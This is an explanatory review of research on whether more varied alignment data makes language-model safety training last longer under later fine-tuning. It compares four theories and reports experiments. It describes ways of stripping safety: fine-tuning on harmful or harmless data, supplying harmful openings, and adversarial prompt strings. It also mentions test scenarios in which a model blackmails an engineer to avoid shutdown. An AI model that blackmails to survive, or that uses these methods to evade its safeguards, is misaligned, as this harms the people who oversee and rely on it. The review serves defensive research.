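# Does Training-Data Diversity Affect How Durable Alignment Training Is in Large Language Models?

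## What alignment training, data diversity and durability mean

A large language model is a program that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, which are adjusted during training. Alignment training is the part of training meant to make the model behave well, for example by being honest, refusing to help someone build a bomb, and not sabotaging the work its users give it. Later training is any training that comes after this, whether it uses harmful examples, uses harmless ones, or is simply the next stage the developer planned.

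Later training adjusts the same weights, so it can weaken or remove what alignment training achieved, even when the new examples are harmless. In the experiments of *GR-SAP* (2026), the share of harmful answers rose in every model during ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics problems. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) recommends more varied alignment data as a remedy, arguing that a model with a broader range of aligned responses reverts less readily. Testing this takes some care, because a dataset can be varied in several unrelated ways and there are several ways to measure how well a behaviour lasts.

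### The stages of training

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because the institute released the data for every training stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text. After pretraining, a model can continue a document, but it does not reliably follow instructions or refuse requests. Midtraining then uses 100 billion tokens rich in code, mathematics and question answering. The next stage uses 50 or 100 billion tokens to accustom the model to long documents.

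The remaining stages turn the text predictor into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses prompts paired with example responses, and makes each token of those responses more probable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses two responses to each prompt, and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other, with a frozen copy of the SFT model as the reference point. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own responses, and training favours those that score well under a scoring rule. A developer can therefore choose exactly how varied the responses are in SFT, but in RL chooses the tasks and the scoring instead.

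Alignment data has usually entered at SFT, as a small part of a large mixture. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model that reasons before answering, about 90,000 of 2.27 million SFT prompts (4%) concern safety. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, added alignment data much earlier. They wrote synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well and mixed them into both pretraining and midtraining, at about 1% of the tokens. Two more stages then included safety data: 150,000 of the 2.15 million conversations in SFT, and 26,000 of the 270,000 pairs in DPO. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also uses alignment data at several stages. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes training on documents about the principles the company wants Claude to follow (its "constitution"), then SFT on conversations, then RL.

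The last stage often happens outside the developer's control. A hospital or a software firm takes a finished model and fine-tunes it for its own task, either on its own machines or through a service that the developer sells. Most research on durability studies this case, including *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2025). But a developer's own DPO or RL also counts as later training when it follows SFT, and it can strengthen or weaken the behavior that SFT put in place. The safety score of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model rose from 64.8 after SFT to 65.3 after DPO and 68.8 after RL, then to 83.6 when the team extended the RL run from 750 steps to 2,300. In contrast, *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) reports that a 1-billion-parameter model refused harmful requests less often after DPO with general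 helpfulness data.

### Five kinds of data diversity

Data diversity means how varied a training set is, and the phrase says little until one adds in what respect.

Prompt diversity is variety in the requests. In *From Macro to Micro*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) sorted 117,000 instructions into topics and built training sets of equal size from few or many topics. In alignment data, the equivalent contrast would be between a set of harmful requests only about fraud and one that also covers weapons, stalking and self-harm.

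Response diversity is variety in the answers, and it can change while the prompts stay the same. Huang and colleagues paired one set of harmful prompts with four sets of safe answers. From least to most diverse, these were a single fixed refusal, differently worded refusals, ordinary safe answers, and safe answers in a range of styles.

Source diversity concerns who or what wrote the data. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) compared three sets of answers to a public collection of about 15,000 questions: the human originals, answers from one model, and answers from four models of similar size made by different companies. They wanted to test whether using several sources would counteract the narrowing that can follow training on model output, which is one of several effects that researchers call model collapse.

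Environment diversity is variety in the settings where the model acts. Anthropic's RL tasks for harmlessness covered many topics, but nearly all of them were plain chats. Kutasov and colleagues kept the user requests, and therefore the topics, the same. They added longer and more varied system prompts (the instructions an operator places before a conversation) and definitions of tools that the model could call but that were not useful for the request.

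Format diversity applies mostly to pretraining and midtraining, where the data consists of documents instead of conversations. Tice and colleagues described the same kinds of AI behaviour in research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, textbook chapters, science fiction and film plots. They used six models to write the nearly 15 million documents, so the collection varies in source as well as format, and they did not set out to separate these two kinds of diversity.

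Even within one kind of diversity, the choice of yardstick affects which dataset counts as diverse. Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, compared eleven metrics on 53 datasets of 10,000 examples each. Some metrics count distinct words. Others convert each example into a point in a space of meanings and measure how far apart the points lie. Still others divide that space into K clusters and compute the entropy

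$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of the dataset that falls in cluster k. If all the examples sit in one cluster, H is 0; if they spread evenly over 20 clusters, it is log 20, or about 3. A set of near-duplicates scattered evenly over the clusters would get a high entropy, although a metric based on the distance to each example's nearest neighbour would call it poor. Yang and colleagues found that each metric favoured datasets selected by its own criterion, and that vocabulary counts hardly distinguished the datasets that trained good models from those that trained bad ones. They proposed a metric of their own, which tracked performance closely, but performance here meant following instructions well. Nobody should assume that the same metric would track refusal or honesty.

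Li and colleagues found something similar at the level of tokens. A wider range of tokens in the responses was associated with better models at all three dataset sizes they tried, but a wider range in the prompts was associated with worse ones. Their tests also scored general helpfulness, but the results show that more diverse data does not always go with better models.

### Variables that move with diversity

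The easiest way to make a dataset more diverse is to add to it, which also makes it bigger. Size has an effect of its own. Hsiung and colleagues measured a harmfulness score, the share of responses to harmful test prompts that a judge model rates unsafe. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model scored 3% after alignment training on their full set of 7,774 examples, about 7% with 5,000 and about 21% with 1,000, all before any later training. An experiment on diversity therefore has to hold the number of examples fixed, as Li and colleagues did. (Some of their smaller, more diverse sets beat larger, less diverse ones, so size does not always win.)

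Quality is harder to hold fixed, because researchers who want more varied responses often get them from a different or stronger model. Differences in quality can have a large effect. Kutasov and colleagues built a dataset in which users ask for advice about ethical dilemmas, and as the last step, Claude rewrote every response to fit the constitution better. The model trained on this dataset misbehaved in about 1% of test scenarios, compared with 19% when the dataset was built the same way but without the rewriting.

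Length can also confound comparisons between data sources. The model-written answers that Schaffelder and Gatt collected were on average three times as long as the human ones, so replacing human answers with model-written ones also changes the length. Some researchers use average length as a measure of diversity, and Li and colleagues include it in their list of such measures. By that measure, a dataset of refusals counts as more diverse if the refusals are longer.

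Durability may also depend on how similar the alignment data is to the later fine-tuning data. Hsiung and colleagues picked two sets of 5,000 safety examples from the same pool, one with the examples whose internal representations in the model were closest to those of the later task and one with the examples farthest away. Models trained on either set started with a harmfulness score of about 7%. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, a harmless collection of general instructions, the model with the similar alignment data scored 44.7% and the other 39.7%. The size of the sets cannot explain that gap, but their diversity might, because a broad alignment set probably contains a few examples close to almost any later task, while a narrow one may contain many or none. Researchers who vary breadth without measuring similarity could therefore mistake one effect for the other.

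### Measuring durability

Durability is how much aligned behaviour remains after later training, and measuring it starts with a score for the behaviour itself. Huang and colleagues define an alignment score

$$S(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_{y} \mathbf{1}[(x,y)\in\mathcal{A}]\;\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big].$$

For a prompt x, the model with weights θ gives each possible response y some probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. The formula adds up the probabilities of the responses in the aligned set $\mathcal{A}$ and averages the result over prompts. There are too many possible responses to list, so researchers sample some and use a judge model to classify them as aligned or not. Others count refusals, for instance by searching for stock phrases such as "I cannot". Counting refusals is easy, but a model that refused every request, including the harmless ones, would get a perfect score.

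With a score in hand, the simplest measure is the final score, S after later training. Erosion is the score before later training minus the score after it; Lu and colleagues use it for refusal. The two can rank models differently. Take two imaginary models that go through the same later training:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe responses before | 95% | 80% |
| Safe responses after | 60% | 55% |
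| Erosion | 35 points | 25 points |
| Share of the starting score lost | 37% | 31% |

Model A is safer at the end, but model B's alignment erodes less. A is therefore the better choice for deployment, while B seems more useful for studying what makes alignment last, since A ends safer only because it started safer.

Erosion can also mislead, because a model with a higher starting score has more to lose. A third measure avoids this by comparing how fast models lose alignment from the same score. Suppose the later training lasted 1,000 steps, and A fell to 80% at step 400 and lost another 20 points over the remaining 600 steps. If B started at 80% and lost 22 points in its first 600 steps, it lost alignment slightly faster than A from the same level, even though its total erosion was smaller. Huang and colleagues compare models this way, at equal safety rates along the curve. The match is imperfect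 because A had already been through 400 steps of later training when it reached 80%, while B had been through none. A cleaner design starts with models that score the same before later training.

Researchers can also count the steps until the behaviour is gone, meaning that its score has fallen below a chosen threshold. The count depends on that threshold and on settings such as the learning rate, so it only supports comparisons within one training recipe. Models that never fall below the threshold have no count, as with A and B at a threshold of 50%. Behaviour that no longer appears in the responses may still have left a trace in the weights. Huang and colleagues trained models to be safe, then trained the safety away, and found that those given more safety training at first relearned it faster from the same low score.

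Each of these numbers describes durability against one particular intervention. In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) measured how often a model's earlier decision survives an attempt to override it. They asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to allow or remove medical claims, first without any policy and then with a policy that contradicted its earlier choice. The old decision survived in 31% of cases when the new instruction was more permissive and in 90% when it was stricter. Fine-tuning the model on examples of the stricter policy reduced the 90% to 55%. For hate speech, fine-tuning towards a stricter policy instead raised the survival rate, to 79% from 52% with an instruction alone. Durability can evidently depend on the kind of pressure applied, so a durability figure should come with a description of the later training used to test it.

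### Three separate questions

The claim that diverse data improves alignment could mean that the model behaves better at the end of alignment training, that its good behaviour carries over to situations unlike the training examples, or that it loses that behaviour more slowly under later training. Diverse data might have all three effects, but each needs its own experiment. To test whether good behaviour carries over, researchers give the same model new kinds of prompts. To test durability, they change the model's weights with further training and then repeat the original prompts.

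Alignment training that improves a model's behaviour on one test may not improve it as much elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues tried to stop Claude from misbehaving in staged scenarios, where it might, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on scenarios much like the test reduced measured misbehaviour from 22% to about 3% in the best variant, but scores on a separate, broader audit of Claude's conduct did not improve to match. The advice dataset, with about 3 million tokens of quite different material, did as well on the staged scenarios and better on the broader audit, a difference that the staged scenarios alone would not have shown.

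Good initial alignment does not guarantee that a model will lose it slowly. The two Llama 2 models with equal-sized alignment sets began at the same harmfulness score and ended five points apart. Lu and colleagues report a similar pattern in models that were within about a point of each other after SFT but lost different amounts of refusal under identical DPO. In both cases the difference appeared only after later training began, so a test at the end of alignment training could not have found it.

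Carry-over and durability are the easiest to confuse, partly because people use "robust" for both. A model might refuse harmful requests in every language and format but stop after fine-tuning on a hundred examples. Another might refuse only in plain English chats but keep doing so through months of further training. Whatever makes a behaviour general might also make it hard to remove, but this is a hypothesis to test.

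The kind of later training also matters. Kutasov and colleagues put four versions of a smaller Claude model through RL and found that the versions with better alignment training beforehand kept their lead, which is evidence of persistence. But the RL used tasks aimed at harmlessness, and the version without the extra alignment training improved during it too. The experiment did not measure how quickly any of the four would lose its alignment under a customer's fine-tuning or a deliberate attempt to remove it.

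## Theories of why later training undoes alignment

Researchers have proposed at least four explanations for why later training undoes alignment, each based on a different factor: the sizes of the pretraining and alignment datasets (elasticity), the position in a response where alignment training acts (shallow alignment), the path the weights take during fine-tuning (curvature), and how concentrated the model's probabilities are (alignment dynamics). Only the alignment dynamics explanation directly links durability to the diversity of the alignment data, although shallow alignment implies that one kind of variety should help.

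### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, compare a model to a spring. Alignment training stretches it away from what it learned in pretraining, and further training lets it snap back. They call this property elasticity, and they derive it by treating the model as a program for compressing text. A model that predicts text well can also compress it well, because it can give short codes to text it predicts with high probability. A token with predicted probability 1/2 takes one bit, and a token with probability 1/1,000 takes about ten. Training raises the probabilities of the training text, so it shortens the code for that text.

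A model of limited size cannot compress all its training data equally well. The total code is shortest when the model gives priority to the largest dataset, which here is the pretraining data rather than the much smaller alignment data. Ji and colleagues compare this to a region spending on its one big city before its villages.

Their theorem covers a large dataset $D_1$ (pretraining), a much smaller one $D_2$ (alignment) and a tiny one $D_3$ (later training). Let $k=|D_1|/|D_2|$, which is very large, and $l=|D_3|/|D_2|$, which is very small. If $\Gamma_1$ and $\Gamma_2$ are the normalised compression rates for pretraining and alignment data, then

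$$\frac{d\Gamma_2}{dl}=\Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\Gamma_1}{dl}\right),$$

where Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". With a pretraining set 1,000 times the size of the alignment set, a little later data changes the fit to the alignment set on the order of 1,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining set.

The proof makes several assumptions. All text consists of two tokens, 0 and 1. Each dataset forms a tree of possible responses, which the model captures perfectly down to some depth and not at all below it. The datasets are statistically independent, and their response probabilities all follow the same Pareto distribution, which has a long tail of unusually large values. Finally, the model trains on all three datasets together. This last assumption is the furthest from practice, because a hospital that fine-tunes a model does not also retrain it on trillions of tokens of pretraining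 text at the same time. The theorem therefore does not account for the order of training.

The direction of the effect is also unclear. Ji and colleagues define the normalised rate as $\Gamma=\log M-\gamma$, where M is the number of responses in the truncated tree and γ is the compressed length divided by the original length. A higher Γ therefore means a shorter code and a better fit. In the theorem, both datasets' rates rise as later data is added, but Ji and colleagues interpret this as a worse fit. The theorem supports at most the claim that the alignment set is the more sensitive of the two, and evidence that its fit gets worse has to come from experiments.

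Ji and colleagues tested whether models move back towards pretraining more easily than away from it. They saved three successive checkpoints of a model during SFT and collected each one's responses to held-out prompts. They then trained later checkpoints on earlier checkpoints' responses, and earlier checkpoints on later checkpoints' responses. Training on the earlier checkpoints' responses gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three base models and three datasets. The gap was sometimes wide (0.227 against 0.323) and sometimes negligible (0.1719 against 0.1721). A lower loss could also mean that early checkpoints write more predictable text.

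A second experiment is more persuasive. The team trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe responses, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe data started safer, fell faster and ended up less safe than the others. Their higher starting point would explain a steeper fall, but not why they finished below models that started lower. The same thing happened when the models were trained on positive and then negative film reviews, when that order was reversed, and when DPO replaced SFT in the second stage of the film-review task. The initial fall was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining. Larger models tend to learn everything from fewer examples, though, so they may just have learned the unsafe data sooner.

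This second experiment is hard to reconcile with the theorem. In the spring analogy, a dataset's size is its stiffness, so with ten times as much alignment data, the model's alignment should shift about a tenth as far under the same disturbance. In the experiment, more alignment data led to a faster fall. Ji and colleagues attribute this to the model's greater distance from its pretrained state, but the formula doesn't include that distance.

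The elasticity theory makes no prediction about diversity. Its result depends only on the sizes of the datasets, and it assumes that they all share one Pareto distribution, which rules out any difference in variety between them. A version with a different distribution for each dataset might yield a prediction. Ji and colleagues did not derive one, though they name the choice of distribution as the theory's main limitation.

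### Shallow alignment

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, locate the weakness at the start of the response. The probability of a harmful response h to a prompt x is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest:

$$\pi(h\mid x)=\pi(h_1\mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1).$$

The probability that a model gives a complete harmful answer is the probability that it begins one multiplied by the probability that it finishes one already begun. Alignment training can bring this product close to zero by lowering only the first probability. The model then almost never begins a harmful answer, but it will finish one if something else begins it.

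Real models look much like this. Llama 2 7B Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its responses to harmful test prompts. Its base model, which has had no alignment training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the same prompts, but to only 2.1% when Qi and colleagues started its responses with "I apologize, but I cannot". They also compared the two models' predictions for each token of a harmful answer, which differed far more over the first few tokens than later on.

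The usual training methods rarely teach a model to stop a harmful response it has already started. People who write SFT examples do not write refusals that start halfway through bomb-making instructions. In RL, a model that always refuses from the first token never produces a half-harmful response, so it is never penalised for one.

The same weakness makes alignment quick to remove. The aligned model gives very low probability to the opening tokens of a harmful answer, so training on harmful answers produces the largest loss and the largest gradient at those positions. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful examples, its harmfulness score rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

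To push alignment deeper, they wrote 256 "safety recovery examples". Each contains a harmful request, the first k tokens of a harmful answer, and then a refusal. Half the time k is zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. Training raises only the probability of the refusal, so the model learns to stop without learning to write the harmful opening. To preserve the model's general ability, they mixed in harmless instructions paired with the original model's answers.

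| Attack on Llama 2 7B Chat | Harmful responses, original model | With recovery examples |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised string added to the prompt | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Repeated sampling with varied settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

None of these attacks changes the weights, so the table measures robustness to new inputs, not durability. Durability improved less. The model with recovery examples lost less safety than the original when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned it on harmless data, but fine-tuning on harmful examples could still make it unsafe. Some of the improvement may also come from doing extra safety training at all, since the original model in the table had none.

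Protecting the first tokens during fine-tuning gives better evidence that they matter for durability. Qi and colleagues changed the fine-tuning objective to strongly limit changes to the model's predictions for the first five tokens and only weakly limit changes after that. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the harmfulness score was 4.6% with this constraint and 88.9% with ordinary SFT. After fine-tuning on a harmless dialogue-summarising task, the scores were 3.2% with the constraint and 23.4% without it, with almost no loss in summary quality. On mathematics, the constraint lowered accuracy by about four points. The method only helps someone who controls the later training, such as a company that sells fine-tuning as a service, and can't protect a model whose weights anyone can download.

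If shallow alignment is the main problem, varying where refusals start in a response should help, and varying their wording should help much less. Ten differently worded refusals that all start at the first token leave the rest of the response as exposed as one refusal does. Presenting the training pairs in stages can also deepen alignment. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares this approach with standard DPO. Between tokens 20 and 100 of unsafe responses, average suppression was 9.0 for the staged version and 3.3 for the standard one. The staged version also resisted supplied openings better, but this again does not test whether alignment survives later training.

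*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) qualifies the claim that alignment is "shallow". The experiments insert the special tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn partway through a response, then examine the model's internal activations at that point. A simple linear classifier can use these activations to separate harmful from harmless responses, and it does so more easily the longer the response has run. The activations therefore encode that a response is harmful well beyond the first few tokens, even when the model continues writing it, so "shallow" describes only the effect of alignment training on the output.

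### The curvature account

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, ask why harmless fine-tuning should touch alignment at all. They score alignment by the average log probability that the model gives to ideal responses, and assume that the aligned model, with weights θ\*, already does as well as possible on this score. At such a peak the slope is zero, so a small change Δθ in the weights causes a loss that is roughly quadratic:

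$$\Delta u\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^{\top}F\,\Delta\theta.$$

F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the model's predictions change when its weights move in each direction. They assume that F is large in a few directions and close to zero in the rest. A random step would almost always move the weights very little in those few directions. In a model with a billion weights, only about a millionth of the step's squared length would fall within any given 1,000 directions. By this reasoning, training on mathematics should be safe.

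Springer and colleagues answer that the path bends. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start and t the training time. For small t,

$$\theta(t)-\theta^{*}=-t\,g+\frac{t^{2}}{2}(\nabla g)\,g+O(t^{3}).$$

The first term is a straight line. The second appears because the gradient changes as the weights move, and it can point into the sensitive directions even if the initial gradient does not. The paper defines the Alignment Instability Condition as three conditions holding together: sensitivity concentrates in a few directions, the initial gradient is nearly perpendicular to them, and the bend towards them has at least some strength γ. Movement into the sensitive directions then grows like $\gamma t^2$. The loss is quadratic in that movement, so it grows like $\gamma^2t^4$, and doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16. This curve is flat at first and then steep,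 which would explain why safety can seem stable before it collapses.

The proof has a gap because its quadratic formula for the loss is an approximation, and the error can be of order $t^3$, since the total distance travelled grows like $t$. The approximation applies when $t$ is small, where $t^3$ is larger than $t^4$ (ten times larger at $t = 0.1$), so the error could be larger than the $t^4$ effect. Springer and colleagues also call the damage inevitable, which is true only for fine-tuning tasks that meet the third condition. They did not measure γ because doing so would take too much computation.

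They tested the first condition and a simpler quantity, the overlap between the weight change and the sensitive directions. They estimated F from 100 safe responses, module by module, and found that a few directions did dominate. They then fine-tuned Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B on seven datasets and had a judge model rate the answers to harmful prompts from 1 (harmless) to 5. When they trained all of Llama's weights, its score rose from 1.11 to between 1.4 and 1.8 after training on the ordinary datasets, to about 3.7 to 3.8 after bad medical or financial advice, and to 4.51 after openly harmful examples. The overlap was higher for the bad advice and the harmful examples than for the ordinary datasets.

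One dataset, a set of 100 harmless Alpaca instructions that earlier researchers had picked for their power to damage safety, did not fit the theory. It raised Llama's score to 3.70, but its overlap did not clearly stand out from that of the ordinary datasets. This was the most important test of the theory, because the content was harmless and the damage was large. The link between overlap and harm also disappeared under LoRA, a cheaper method that trains small added matrices in place of the full weights. Two of the LoRA runs on ordinary data left Llama at 1.10, so fine-tuning does not always do damage. Even where the overlap score works, it is calculated from the final weight change, so a path that led straight into the sensitive directions would score as highly as one that curved into them.

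None of the three conditions involves the variety of the alignment data. Varied data might spread alignment over more directions and make each one less critical, or it might give later training more to disrupt. Springer and colleagues derive neither result. They mention diversity only as a possible reason for the Alpaca exception, and there they mean the diversity of the later training data.

### Alignment dynamics

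Huang and colleagues derive how one step of SFT changes the alignment score S, the probability of an aligned response averaged over prompts. The derivation is easiest to follow for a single prompt with a one-token response, where S is the total probability of the aligned tokens.

The model gives each token i a raw score $z_i$, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, $\pi_i=e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Let $a_i$ be the probability of token i given that the response is aligned, and $b_i$ its probability given that the response is not. Then

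$$\pi=S\,a+(1-S)\,b.$$

Narrow alignment means that a puts most of its probability on a few tokens.

Suppose that token i makes up a share $q_i$ of the responses in the later training data. SFT minimises $-\sum_i q_i\log\pi_i$, whose derivative with respect to $z_i$ is $\pi_i-q_i$. Training therefore pushes a logit up if the model underpredicts the token and down if it overpredicts it. All the logits depend on the same weights, so a push on one also moves others. For a small learning rate η,

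$$\Delta z=\eta K(q-\pi),$$

where the matrix K, called the kernel, records how far a push on each token's logit moves every other token's.

The next step is to convert logits back into probabilities. To first order, the softmax gives $\Delta\pi_i=\pi_i\big(\Delta z_i-\sum_j\pi_j\Delta z_j\big)$. Adding this up over the aligned tokens, and writing π in terms of a and b, gives

$$\Delta S=S(1-S)\,(a-b)^{\top}\Delta z.$$

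Now substitute the expression for Δz and split π into its two parts:

$$\Delta S=\eta\,S(1-S)\Big[\underbrace{(a-b)^{\top}Kq}_{\text{driving force}}\;\underbrace{-\,S(a-b)^{\top}Ka-(1-S)(a-b)^{\top}Kb}_{\text{rebound force}}\Big].$$

The later data q appears only in the driving force. The rebound force depends on the model's current state, and narrowness has its effect through that dependence.

It is easiest to see when K is the identity matrix, so that each logit moves independently. No token is both aligned and non-aligned, so the products of a and b vanish and the rebound force becomes

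$$R=-S\sum_i a_i^2+(1-S)\sum_j b_j^2.$$

The sum of squared token probabilities measures how narrow the distribution is. It equals 1 if one token has all the probability, and 1/m if m tokens share it equally.

If a model gives an aligned response 90% of the time and spreads the other 10% equally over 20 non-aligned tokens, the non-aligned part of the rebound force is 0.1 × 1/20 = 0.005. If the model always refuses with the same token, the aligned part is −0.9 and the rebound force is −0.895. If it spreads its refusals equally over ten tokens, the aligned part is −0.09 and the rebound force is −0.085. In both cases, the change in S is the rebound force multiplied by S(1−S) = 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and by the learning rate.

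The rebound is the part of the training step that pushes down whatever the model currently outputs, in proportion to its probability. A single refusal token with 90% of the probability gets a push of 0.9η, while ten tokens with 9% each get pushes of 0.09η. Calling the rebound a "force" is slightly misleading because it does nothing on its own. If the later data matched the model's current outputs exactly, the driving force would cancel it and S would not move.

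To see the whole effect, suppose that the later data consists of the 20 non-aligned tokens in equal shares. The driving force is then −0.05 in both cases. In general, with m equally likely aligned tokens and n equally likely non-aligned ones, the two forces add up to

$$-S\left(\frac1m+\frac1n\right).$$

In this simple case, the model with one refusal loses alignment seven times as fast as the model with ten, whatever the value of S. Further variety helps less, and going from ten refusals to 100 slows the loss by a factor of only 2.5, because the 1/n term remains. The same arithmetic applies to alignment training, so the model with one refusal would also learn alignment seven times as fast.

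For full responses, Huang and colleagues add up similar terms over every position, weighting each by the probability of the text so far and by S(1−S) at that position. The S(1−S) factor explains much of why alignment looks shallow. After "I cannot", a refusal is almost certain, so S is close to 1 and the factor is close to 0. Most of the change in the score therefore comes from early tokens, where the outcome is still uncertain. This also means that ten refusals that all begin "I cannot" count as only one at the position that affects the score most.

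Huang and colleagues' experiment with four sets of safe answers was consistent with the prediction about narrowness. They describe their experiments as consistency checks because they cannot measure the two forces directly in a large model.

### How far the assumptions hold

The identity kernel probably overstates the benefit of variety. It treats "Sorry, I can't help" and "I'm afraid I can't assist" as unrelated, so pushing one down leaves the other unchanged. In a real model, the two almost certainly share much of the same machinery. If a push on any of the ten refusals moves each of the others 90% as far, the narrowness term is $a^{\top}Ka$ = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91, close to the 1 for a single refusal. On this theory, the benefit should come from variety in how the weights produce the responses, and rewording a refusal may add little of that.

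The simple formula also assumes that the later training uses the same prompt as the safety test. When the later data is mathematics, the full formula for the rebound force combines the model's predictions on mathematics prompts with its predictions on harmful ones, and the kernel determines how strongly the two interact. The result may no longer behave like a sum of squares, so the prediction about narrowness is better supported for harmful fine-tuning than for harmless fine-tuning.

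The theory also assumes that the kernel stays roughly stable during training. Huang and colleagues rely on earlier work that checked this for short runs of full-parameter SFT. Their own runs used 8,192 examples per stage for most tasks and learning rates between 2 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶. Qi and colleagues' attack with 100 harmful examples used a learning rate 20 to 100 times higher, and it is not obvious that the kernel would stay stable at that rate. Huang and colleagues say it is unclear whether the theory holds at industrial scale, and they do not apply it to pretraining.

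The derivation also drops terms in η², which is reasonable for small steps. In the single-refusal example with η = 0.1, the formula predicts that S falls by 0.0085, and the exact softmax calculation gives 0.0088. With η = 1, the predicted fall is 0.085 and the exact fall is 0.122. Large steps therefore reduce S by more than the formula predicts in this example, even with a fixed kernel.

The split into two forces holds only for SFT, because it uses the SFT gradient π − q. The earlier equation, which relates ΔS to Δz, holds for any small update, so one could substitute the DPO or RL gradient. Huang and colleagues leave this for future work. Ji and colleagues saw models rebound under DPO, but they did not vary how narrow the alignment data was.

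### Where the accounts conflict

The accounts conflict on whether more alignment training makes alignment more fragile. In Ji and colleagues' experiments, the models trained on the most safe data fell fastest. In the identity-kernel case, the speed of the fall is proportional to $S^2(1-S)$, which is highest when $S$ is two-thirds. A model with $S$ at 99% should therefore begin to fall about an eighth as fast as one at 90%, if both are equally narrow. Both accounts could hold if extra training on safe data also made the responses narrower, but neither team measured that.

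The theories also differ on where a model ends up. Under elasticity, it returns to its pretrained state. Huang and colleagues took models whose safety scores had fallen back to the level from before alignment training, and measured the average log probability per token that these models gave to the original alignment data. In one set of Gemma 2 2B runs, the figure was −1.38 for the model that had never had the alignment training, −1.15 after 128 steps of it and −1.04 after 1,024 steps. The models that had been through alignment training still gave its data a higher probability, even though all of the models now behaved about equally badly. A pull towards pretraining is consistent with this result but does not explain it.

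The disagreement about data is more direct. Springer and colleagues argue that better data curation cannot fix the fragility of alignment, while Huang and colleagues recommend diverse alignment data as a remedy. The disagreement is partly about whether the aim is to stop the loss of alignment or to slow it. In the identity-kernel example, the sum of the two forces stays negative however many refusals the model has, so harmful training eventually undoes alignment no matter how varied the alignment data is. Slowing the loss might still matter a great deal to a developer if it took 1,000 steps instead of ten.

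The shallow alignment and alignment dynamics theories both imply that varied responses make alignment more durable, but they concern different kinds of variety. If a dataset has one fixed refusal that appears at many depths in a response, Qi and colleagues' account implies that the alignment should be robust. The formula of Huang and colleagues implies that it should erode quickly, because the model's first token is still concentrated on one opening. If a dataset has many different openings, all at the start of the response, the two predictions are reversed. The recovery examples helped a great deal against supplied openings and much less against later training. The formula would predict roughly this result if the model still opened most of its refusals in the same few ways, though Qi and colleagues did not set out to test this.

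## How much alignment later fine-tuning removes, and whether the variety of that later data matters

Fine-tuning on harmless data usually makes a model refuse fewer harmful requests. The published drops range from almost nothing to more than 25 percentage points, depending on the model, the task, the training settings and the scoring method. It is much less clear whether the variety of the later data matters, because few researchers have changed that variety while keeping everything else fixed. They have more often studied mixing safety examples into the later data, and in that work they have partly separated the effect of variety from the effects of other features.

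### Early evidence

Much of this research goes back to *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned two models that had already been through extensive alignment training, Llama 2 7B Chat, whose weights are public, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI let customers fine-tune for a fee. They made a single pass through public datasets of ordinary instructions, then tested the models with 330 harmful requests in 11 categories, based on the uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 rated each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the table shows the share of answers rated 5.

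| Later data | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Alpaca | Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly (general instructions) | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Dolly | Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | Llama 2 7B Chat | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt. Training on openly harmful data raised the rate much more, to 80% or more in both models. Models trained on harmless data lost only part of their alignment and still did not give the worst kind of answer to most harmful requests.

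After fine-tuning on each of the harmless datasets, both models complied more often with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with other harmful requests. The team suggested that the original alignment data might have covered these categories less well, which would make alignment less durable there. They could not check this because neither company had published its alignment data, and they noted that an imbalance in the pretraining data could produce the same pattern.

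### Measurements on newer models

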